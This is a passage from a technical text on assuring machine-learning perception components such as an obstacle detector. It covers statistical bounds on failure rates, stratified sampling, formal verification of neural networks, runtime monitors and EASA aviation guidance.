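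Skoglund and colleagues use the example of a truck that reverses towards a loading dock while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. The simulator can place the sun anywhere in the sky, but they judged that it could not reliably reproduce glare in the lens. So they lowered the simulator's rating whenever the sun was within 10 degrees of the horizon and in a certain range of directions. The program moves those tests to a scale model of the truck with real hardware. The rule is sensible, but it is based on judgement rather than a measured difference in detection rates, and it only works for a problem that somebody has already noticed.

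Artificially altered photographs avoid some of the problems of a fully simulated scene. The street, the sign and the camera are real, and the original label usually still applies, so the tester needs no new oracle. But the added weather can be unrealistic. In real fog, a distant pedestrian loses far more contrast than a near one, whereas a uniform haze laid over the image affects both equally. A detector could therefore fail on the haze but work in real fog, or the reverse. Sahu and Carlan used artificial snow and fog because collecting real images takes so much work, and they leave open whether such images are good enough for testing. Testers could check this by photographing the same signs in real snow and comparing the miss rates.

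## From test results to a bound on the failure rate

A search can show that the obstacle detector fails when fog and a dirty lens coincide, but not how often it will fail on the road. To estimate that, testers need a representative sample, in which situations appear as often as they will in real use. They can then calculate how high the failure probability could plausibly be, even if the detector passes every test.

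### The bound from tests without a failure

Let p be the failure probability, here the chance that the detector misses an obstacle in one encounter drawn at random from real driving. If the tests are independent, the detector passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

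For more than about 30 tests the result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | 28% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The detector could pass nine randomly chosen tests and still miss more than a quarter of all obstacles. The nine-test covering array does not support even that figure, because its tests are not a random sample.

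Statisticians call this a bound at 95% confidence. It means a detector with a failure probability above 28% would pass nine random tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a detector that has passed them has a 95% chance of having a failure probability below 28%. Bertolino and Strigini's 10,000 programs showed how much two such probabilities can differ.

The tests also have to be independent. Misses cluster in successive frames, so 300 frames of one encounter are closer to one independent test than to 300.

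Bounding the failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence in each of the 81 classes takes 299 passes per class, or 24,219 tests. That is too few to support all 81 claims at once, because if the true failure probability were 1% in every class, about four classes would still pass all 299 tests by chance. A standard correction divides the 5% chance of error by 81, which raises the requirement to 736 passes per class, or 59,616 in total.

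If the testers instead drew 24,219 encounters at random from real driving and the detector passed them all, the overall failure probability would be below about 1 in 8,000. But the detector could still fail every time on a class that makes up 1 in 10,000 encounters without exceeding that bound.

### Allowing for some failures

A rule that rejects the detector after a single failure needs the fewest tests, but it can reject good detectors. A detector with a failure probability of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. Testers can allow one failure if they run 473 tests. They have to choose the rule before testing, because adding tests after each failure until the result looks acceptable gives a bad detector several chances to pass.

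Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a standard formula for the number of tests that limits both kinds of mistake. If p₀ is the highest acceptable failure probability and p is the lower one that the developers expect, then

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1−p)) + z₂√(p₀(1−p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the tester is willing to reject a good component and to accept a bad one. Both are 1.645 for a 5% chance of each mistake. With p = 0.5% and p₀ = 1%, the formula gives about 3,100 tests, ten times as many as the rule that allows no failures requires.

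### Two careful testers, two accuracies

More tests do not help if the sample has the wrong mix of situations. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that tells dogs from cats in photographs, and correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on a random German photograph of either animal is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but each would get much the same wrong figure with a hundred times as many photographs in the same mix. Both could have got 90.7% by weighting their results to match the real ratio of dogs to cats.

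Wiesbrock objects that combination testing ignores how often situations occur. In the detector's nine-test array, a third of the tests have fog, whether fog accounts for 1% of real driving or 30%. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) tested an object detector with sets of tests covering combinations of two, three and four conditions, and the results did not reproduce the accuracy its developers had stated. In *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) compared combination tests with tests chosen by probability and concluded that the statistical make-up of the test set significantly influences the result. The objection is a good reason not to quote a failure rate from a covering array, but a much weaker argument against using covering arrays to look for failures, their intended purpose.

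### An ontology with probabilities

Wiesbrock's remedy is a "probabilistically extended ontology", which adds the probability of each class to the kind of ontology that engineers already use to describe an ODD's conditions, values and relations. If three in seven of the animals photographed are dogs and a third of dogs are black, one photograph in seven should show a black dog. A program draws test descriptions at random according to these probabilities, and engineers find or generate matching images.

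The detector's 81 classes would need 80 probabilities, and a realistic ODD would need far more than anyone could maintain. Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the share of each value and a rough description of how the conditions depend on each other. In a railway example, the modeller enters how common each type of line and each degree of curvature is, then marks their relation as "linear", meaning that faster lines tend to be straighter. A program then works out a full set of probabilities that fits these inputs. The detector would need eight numbers and a few relations.

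The weakness is that the frequencies of individual values do not determine how often they occur together. Suppose that 2% of encounters happen in fog and 5% with a dirty lens. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 0.1% of encounters, but if they are related, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 2%. Without data on the combination, the modeller has to guess its frequency, and any error carries over into the estimated failure rate. Wiesbrock replies that any approximation of the real mix is better than none. That is reasonable for average accuracy, which depends mostly on common situations, but less so when most failures come from a rare combination.

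Wiesbrock also proposes dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. This is weaker than assuming that one pass can count for a whole class, because a class may contain both passes and failures. Splitting fog into thin and dense follows this rule. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly apply the rule systematically with realistic resources.

### Rare situations and severe failures

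A tester who samples strictly by frequency will run nearly all the tests on ordinary driving. If the two classes in which the detector misses everything make up one encounter in 10,000, a representative sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including neither class. Sahu and Carlan begin their case for defect-based testing with this difficulty. They consider it infeasible to measure a false-negative rate on data covering every real situation, so in their view testers have to limit the data and make sure it covers the critical inputs.

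An average can also hide a group of people for whom the system is unsafe. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock proposes setting the limit for each group separately and drawing a representative sample within each. Engineers can do the same for operating conditions such as fog at dusk.

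### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the tester decides how many tests each class gets and corrects for it afterwards. If w is a class's share of real use, then

failure probability = Σ w × (failures in the class / tests in the class)

The sum runs over all classes. This is the correction used in importance sampling, except that the tester fixes the number of tests in each class. With made-up results for the detector and only the weather as a condition, it works like this:

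| Weather | Share of real encounters | Tests | Misses | Miss rate | Share × miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 90% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Rain | 9% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Fog | 1% | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 0.060% |

The detector missed 66 obstacles in 3,000 tests, or 2.2%, but the weighted estimate of its miss rate in real driving is 0.195%. The tester also learns that the miss rate in fog is about 6%. A representative sample of 3,000 would have contained only about 30 encounters in fog, and there would have been a 16% chance that the detector missed none of them.

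This allocation of tests makes the overall estimate slightly less precise. If the miss rates in the table are the true ones, the typical chance error is 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for a representative sample of the same size. Most of that error comes from clear weather, which has 90% of the weight but only a third of the tests. A tester who can run more tests should therefore add them in clear weather to improve the overall estimate, and in fog to improve the estimate for fog.

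Testers can also reweight existing results by assigning each old test to its class. Wiesbrock suggests this for test sets originally chosen by combination. Reweighting works only if every class that occurs in real use has some tests, because no weight can correct for a missing result, but the nine-test array leaves 72 of the 81 classes empty. The tests in each class must also be typical of that class, because weighting cannot make images from one misty morning representative of fog.

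### One failure in a billion hours

Even with perfect sampling, it is not practical to show by testing that a system meets the strictest safety targets. Civil aircraft often have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

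By the 3/n rule, confirming a target of at most one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one vehicle. Ten thousand vehicles running day and night would need about 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, also 1993) does the calculation for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If the software just met this target, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to occur with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000. At ten inputs a second, the probability of failure per input could be no higher than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

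They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Extrapolation has even less basis for a neural network, because retraining does not remove faults one at a time.

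The other shortcut, testing faster than real time, helps greatly if the system rarely receives an input. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller with ten inputs a second would need more than a million years, because it receives 36,000 inputs in each hour of flight.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an assessor's beliefs and updates them with the test results. If the assessor begins with no information about the failure rate, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is

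t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Evidence from outside the tests adds limited confidence. If a company's development method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n+1)/(n+2), which is only 86% after five successes out of five. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which safety engineers could never assume fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act).

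In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and found its basic message still valid, although faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then become more important than the number of tests. Three billion hours at ten images a second is about 10¹⁴ images, which a large data centre could plausibly process but people could not label. If the simulator leaves out the kind of fog that makes the detector fail, running it for longer will not reveal the problem.

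They also corrected a common misreading of their paper, that testing can never support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate for its predecessor, Sizewell B. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

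### Prior beliefs an assessor can defend

An assessor who has good reason to trust a component before testing needs fewer tests. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and the invented parts can affect the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only statements that the assessor can defend, such as a 70% chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. Many complete priors fit such a statement, and the assessor calculates the result for the least favourable one.

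Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much this caution costs. Their ordinary prior treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The conservative version keeps only the chances it gives to three ranges: below 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. In one of their cases, the aim is an 82% chance that the software will handle the next 1,000 demands without a failure. The total number of test demands needed is:

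| Failures during testing | Ordinary prior | Conservative method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,602 | 51,882 |
| 1 | 9,681 | 56,634 |
| 2 | 14,766 | 81,955 |
| 3 | 19,852 | 107,674 |

With a stricter aim, a single failure can make the target permanently unreachable. The least favourable prior places all the belief in "below 1 in a million" at exactly zero. But software that never fails cannot have produced the failure, so the failure eliminates that possibility. The prior places the belief in the middle range at its upper end, 1 in 10,000. However many successes follow, this is now the best possibility left, and the chance of handling the next 1,000 demands can never rise above

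(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 90.5%

An assessor who needs a guaranteed chance of 95% might never reach it, even if the software ran forever without failing. If the assessor had justified only two ranges, the guaranteed chance would stay at zero.

Salako and Muhammad argue that this result shows what the evidence has not ruled out. For a learned component, however, the assessor can rule out more. Nobody believes an obstacle detector is perfect, so the assessor can defend a minimum failure probability of, say, one in a billion. The worst case can then no longer include any belief that the failure probability is zero, and a long enough run of successes can raise the chance above 90.5%.

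The method is conservative only for the claim it was set up for, because the least favourable prior for one claim may be favourable to another. The results also assume that demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence had a significant impact. For the most extreme targets, the initial beliefs strongly influence the answer, so those beliefs need strong evidence.

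When a component fails a test and is then repaired, earlier work recommended counting the failure and assuming that the repair made no difference. This is more cautious than starting the count afresh, but it may not be cautious enough for a neural network, because retraining can make the network worse.

### From missed images to missed obstacles

The failure rate per image differs from the failure rate for the vehicle. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) connects the two for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the learned component to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. The camera supplies 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore misses a sign only if the network fails on seven or more images.

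If the network misses a sign in any one image with probability q, and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign altogether is

Σ C(12, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. At q = 0.1 this is about 5 in 100,000, well within the limit. A network that is wrong on one image in ten could apparently be good enough. Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent test images would be enough to measure the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error.

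But successive images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose one sign in ten is in glare, and the network misses those signs in all 12 images but makes no other mistakes. The miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system now misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai therefore uses the formula to set requirements, not to verify them. To verify the limit directly, testers would have to treat each approach to a sign as one test, and by the 3/n rule they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

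Other safeguards can reduce what a component has to achieve. Suppose that an obstacle appears in a vehicle's path once every 100 hours, the camera's detector misses one in 1,000 of these obstacles, and a radar misses one in 1,000 of those that the detector missed. The vehicle then fails to notice an obstacle once in

100 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 100 million hours

Testing the whole vehicle to that level would take 300 million hours without a failure, while bounding each sensor's failure rate takes only about 3,000 passed tests. However, the radar must be tested on obstacles that the detector missed, and ordinary driving produces one every 100,000 hours. Testing the radar on ordinary obstacles instead assumes that the two sensors fail independently.

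Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately designed systems are unlikely to fail independently, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Suppose that 2% of obstacles are difficult, and that each of two sensors independently misses half of these and detects all the others. Each sensor then misses 1% of all obstacles, so a tester who assumed independence across all obstacles would expect both to miss one in 10,000. Both actually miss one in 200, which is 50 times as many. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates where a safety argument most depends on it.

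## Behaviour between and beyond the tested conditions

A representative sample can bound the obstacle detector's average failure rate, but engineers also want to know how it behaves in particular situations they never tested. If the detector recognises a pedestrian at visibilities of 200 and 400 metres, that does not guarantee it will do so at 300 metres. Bridge engineers routinely infer untested behaviour from test results. They know that a bridge that holds 30 tonnes will also hold 20 because, by the laws of mechanics, the lighter load puts less stress on it.

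Learned components have no comparable theory. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a system with many possible states can feasibly be tested comprehensively only if engineers can describe its performance envelope, which lets them interpolate between tests and extrapolate beyond them. This is difficult for machine-learning systems because small changes in the input often change their behaviour chaotically.

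### How far a test result extends

Suppose the detector gives the pedestrian a score of 0.70 at 200 metres and 0.90 at 400 metres, and reports an obstacle above 0.50. A straight line between the two results gives 0.80 at 300 metres. That is only a guess, because the score could fall to 0.10 between the tests and rise again. To rule this out, an engineer needs a limit on how fast the score can change. A Lipschitz constant L is such a limit. For any two inputs a and b,

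|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L × |a − b|

Between two tests that are s apart, the score can then fall no lower than

(f(a) + f(b)) / 2 − L × s / 2

With L = 0.002 per metre, the lowest possible score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the detector finds this pedestrian at every visibility between the two tests. With L = 0.01, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.20, which does not rule out a missed detection. To guarantee detection with this larger L, the tests would have to be at visibilities less than about 60 metres apart.

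Engineers cannot determine L from tests alone. The two results give an average slope of 0.001 per metre, but the score may change much faster somewhere between them. For a neural network, engineers can calculate a safe value for L from the weights by multiplying the layers' maximum amplifications. Ten layers that each at most double a change give L = 1,024. If black is 0 and white is 1, a score 0.2 above the threshold is then guaranteed to stay above it only for changes smaller than about 0.0002, or a twentieth of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. The score can usually tolerate much larger changes, because one image rarely produces the maximum amplification in every layer. Bensalem and colleagues describe methods that tighten such bounds step by step, and others that estimate them by sampling, which gives no proof.

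This L also applies to pixel values, not to visibility. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and testing every combination of two values for each would take 2³⁰⁷² tests. In practice, engineers can therefore extend a test result only to images very close to the one they tested.

### Proving that small changes are harmless

Formal verification tools make these neighbourhoods larger by analysing the whole network. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a requirement on the output. Usually the set contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel, and the requirement is that the network's answer stays the same. The tool proves that the requirement holds, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

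Part of the small network from the coverage examples is enough to show how a proof works:

```
first layer:    A = 4x + y         B = −2y             C = y − x
second layer:   D = 2A − 7B + C    E = 3A + 6B − 5C
```

Negative sums become zero. Let D be the score for "clear road" and E the score for "obstacle", and let x range from 1 to 2 and y from 0 to 1. Then A lies between 4 and 9. B and C are never positive, so both neurons output zero. This leaves D = 2A, which lies between 8 and 18, and E = 3A, which lies between 12 and 27.

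The two ranges overlap, so they do not prove that "obstacle" always wins. But E cannot be 12 while D is 18, because both depend on the same A. A tool that keeps the formulas as well as the ranges finds that E − D = A, which is at least 4, so "obstacle" always wins. The tool can also prove this by splitting the range of x into four parts and the range of y into two, because the lowest E then exceeds the highest D in each of the eight pieces.

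In larger networks, many neurons are on for some images in the set and off for others. The tool encloses the output of such a neuron between two straight lines, which makes the bounds looser. When the bounds become too loose, it considers "on" and "off" separately. Each neuron treated this way can double the number of cases.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, far beyond the 10,000 hidden neurons that Bensalem and colleagues gave in 2023 as the limit for approximate bounds. However, only 18 problems involved this network, and some changed only a single pixel. The competition also included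 a cut-down object detector for images 52 pixels wide.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the winning tool settled only 62.5% of the problems on vision transformers, though these networks were small. On networks that recognise traffic signs, it found 43 counterexamples and no proofs.

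Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one network correctly classified 83.5% of its test images, which were 32-by-32-pixel photographs. For 66.0% of the test images, a tool could prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 would make the network wrong. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

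The tools themselves can have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the tool in fourth place gave 94. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, gave none. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

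### Why such proofs do not cover fog

Fog changes pixels by much more than 2 or 8 levels. Suppose a pedestrian 100 metres away wears a coat with a brightness of 40, and the foggy background has a brightness of 200. The thin fog described earlier preserves 74% of the contrast, so the coat appears at about 82, a change of roughly 40 levels. In dense fog the change is about 150.

Allowing larger changes does not solve the problem. If every pixel may change by 80 levels, the set includes an image in which the coat and the background are both at 120. The pedestrian is then invisible, and a good detector should fail to find them. The set has to contain foggy images without containing every other image that differs as much from the original.

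Verifiers can bound a network's output over a whole range of conditions when the change depends on a few numbers. Brightness is the easiest case, because one number shifts every pixel together. Rotation is harder, because each pixel changes in its own way as the camera turns. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers camera turns as small as 0.00025 degrees in either direction, or shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Covering a turn of one degree in steps that small would take 2,000 proofs for a single photograph. The problems also replace the true set of rotated images with separate limits for each pixel, which admits many images that no rotation could produce.

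A second network can also generate the test images. In one group of problems, a generator turns five numbers into an image of a road with a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance to the vehicle, and the other four vary the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from the image, and the verification tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of these 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

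This is closer to what a tester of obstacle detectors needs, but the result depends on the generator. A counterexample may mean only that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance. A proof covers only images the generator can draw, so it does not apply to fog if the generator never learned to draw fog.

### Three checks during a landing

Since no test or proof covers every situation, engineers add runtime monitors that watch for situations in which the component may be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

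- The ODD monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was on a normal approach, for example no more than 3 nautical miles out and banked by no more than 10 degrees.
- The unusual-input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
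- The model monitor looked at numbers inside the network. The researchers had grouped the values behind correct detections in training and drawn a box around each group. The monitor rejected a detection whose values fell outside every box.

A monitor misses an error if it accepts an image that the network got wrong, and it raises a false alarm if it rejects one that the network got right. Dario and colleagues call the share of all images with missed errors the residual hazard, and the share with false alarms the availability cost. The safety gain is the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected.

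They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. The first three columns of figures are per 1,000 images, and the last is calculated from those three.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors missed | False alarms | Error rate on accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Unusual inputs | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
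| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors removed almost half the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting that many at random would have removed about 82 errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors did. The answers they accepted were nearly as likely to be wrong as those of the network without monitors. Only the model monitor did much better than chance on its own, though the ODD monitor is meant to enforce the limits of the design, not to predict errors. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

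The second experiment altered the images. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images. The unusual-input monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of all images, because it rejected 95% of them, including many that the network had got right. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the monitor caught only about a sixth of these errors, probably because the blur left the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

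The network and the model monitor both performed worst under the heaviest noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of images and the monitor caught only 6% of the errors. The monitor examines the values behind each detection, so it may have had nothing to examine when the network found no runway. Missing an object entirely is the most dangerous kind of error for an obstacle detector.

False alarms matter more when the component is rarely wrong. If a detector is wrong on one image in 1,000, and its monitor catches 90% of the errors but also raises an alarm on 1% of the images the detector gets right, about 11 alarms in 12 are false. At ten images a second, the vehicle gets a false alarm about every ten seconds. Acting only after several alarms in a row would help but would also delay the response to a real error.

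### Combining uncertainty with the weather

A monitor can also use an estimate of the network's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout produces one by running the same image through the network several times, with different neurons switched off at random each time. Scores of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.90 suggest a stable answer, while a spread such as 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60 suggests uncertainty. The network can still be consistently wrong, especially in conditions missing from its training data.

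*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) therefore combines this measure with conditions the vehicle observes, such as rain, fog, light and its own speed. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with tables of how likely each value is given the others. For example, with made-up numbers, scores that agree closely might mean a 99% chance of a correct detection in clear weather but only 85% in dense fog. When a sensor reports fog, the program updates the estimate.

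This makes sense, because the same score can deserve less trust in fog. However, the tables start from expert judgement, and the paper presents a proof of concept for automated parking without measuring how many errors the method catches. The researchers also used simulation results to learn finer boundaries for the ODD. In heavy rain at speeds above 57 km/h, one learned rule permits driving when the fog value is below about 2,615 and forbids it above that. Elsewhere the paper measures fog as visibility in metres. If the rule does too, it lets the car drive in thick fog but not in thin fog, so a person should check such rules before a vehicle follows them.

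### A simple checker and a safe fallback

In 2016, Koopman and Wagner proposed assigning all the safety requirements to a monitor without any machine learning. The learned software drives, and the monitor shuts it down if the vehicle leaves a defined safety envelope. A fault in the learned software then makes the vehicle drive badly or stop, but should not make it dangerous. They had used such a monitor to stop an unmanned vehicle that went too fast. They thought engineers could then rely on existing software safety methods, even though certifying the learned algorithms remained hard.

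Speed is easy to check, but whether the road is clear is not. Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A checker for the obstacle detector could use lidar instead and brake whenever something solid is closer than the stopping distance. At speed v, with reaction time r and braking deceleration a, this is

v × r + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with r = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 m/s², the vehicle needs about 43 metres to stop. If the lidar's range in dense fog is only 30 metres, the checker has to limit the speed to about 58 km/h. Engineers can write this rule in a few lines and test it with conventional methods such as MC/DC. The rule does not require pedestrian recognition, but it still depends on the lidar, which can miss a dark coat or register thick fog as an obstacle.

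The vehicle also needs a safe way to respond. Koopman and Wagner call this a "safing mission", such as diverting an aircraft to another airport. A car needs only a few seconds to stop or reach the side of the road, so the fallback system has a simple task and little time in which to fail. A landing aircraft cannot stop, so it would have to abort the approach and climb. A car that stops in its lane after a false alarm can still cause a rear-end collision.

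Koopman and Wagner also suggested deploying vehicles in phases and permitting a wider range of scenarios in each one, much as Porter and colleagues later proposed. The monitor's log can help engineers decide when to start the next phase, but a low number of interventions could mean either that the detector is rarely wrong or that the monitor rarely catches its errors.

### Testing the monitor

One way to test a monitor is fault injection, or deliberately feeding it bad data. Koopman and Wagner report that it revealed failures in autonomous systems caused by invalid numbers, out-of-date data and clocks that ran backwards, and that it commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed. Even a monitor with good rules can fail if it accepts an old "road clear" message as new.

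Measuring how many of the detector's errors the monitor catches takes much longer. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of them, testers need 299 errors, and the monitor must catch them all. If the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, collecting that many errors takes about 300,000 encounters. Altered images produce errors faster, but the result for one alteration is a poor guide to the result for another. In the landing study, the unusual-input monitor caught every error under noise but only a sixth under medium frosted blur. Each time engineers retrain the detector, they also have to redraw a model monitor's boxes and repeat the tests.

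Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-step method for obtaining a guarantee for a network together with its monitor. Engineers first analyse how a wrong detection affects the whole system, and then analyse the learned component in detail. An average error rate is enough if the detector's failures are unrelated to those of other parts. If the failures are related, as when fog disables both the camera and the lidar, the guarantee has to apply to each individual input.

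For the component, they suggest a monitor with boxes for both good and bad past behaviour. It accepts a detection in a good box and rejects one in a bad box. Each box needs a statement of the form

P(error rate in the box ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the permitted error rate and 1 − δ the confidence. If 1,000 new, independent inputs fall in a good box and the network is right on all of them, the 3/n rule gives ε = 0.3% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula that Bensalem and colleagues mention, gives only 3.9%.

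Engineers also have to estimate how often future inputs will fall in these boxes. If 90% fall in good boxes with error rates of at most 0.3%, and the monitor treats everything else as unsafe, it accepts a wrong answer on at most 0.27% of all inputs, and 10% trigger the fallback. Bensalem and colleagues leave to future work exactly how to combine this estimate with the bounds on the error rates. Making claims about 100 boxes at once would also require more data for each box, just as it did for each class when testers made claims about all 81.

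The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the recordings contain no sun glare, an image with glare may still produce internal values inside a good box. The monitor would then accept the detection, although none of the data behind the guarantee included glare.

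## What regulators and standards require

A developer who has tested the obstacle detector across its classes and bounded its failure rate must still convince someone else that the vehicle is safe enough to use. Most documents on what that person should ask for are guidance or voluntary standards, and they contain few numbers.

### European aviation rules in draft

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance is not binding, but EASA can refer to it when telling a manufacturer what it expects in a particular certification project.

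Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the regulations for each field of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human user present. In a September paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still described both the specifications and the third issue as proposals.

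EASA's 2024 guidance leaves many details to an industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, was still writing the standard when the guidance appeared.

### Complete and representative data

EASA's 2024 guidance consists of numbered objectives, many with methods for meeting them that EASA expects to accept. An applicant first lists the parameters of the learned component's operational design domain (ODD). EASA notes that these can include sensor properties, such as a camera's contrast or the blur caused by vibration, which a list of weather and light conditions would not include. Experts then review the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them.

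The data have to be complete and representative. To check completeness, the applicant can divide the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and count the data points in each box. For the obstacle detector, that means counting the images in each of the 81 classes. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes a two-year EU research project on such checks. Based on the project's results, EASA concludes that applicants have to assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement.

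To be representative, the data must follow the right distribution. A standard statistical test can check this for a measurable property such as altitude or brightness. EASA concedes that such properties may not describe images well enough, since nobody can list every possible background.

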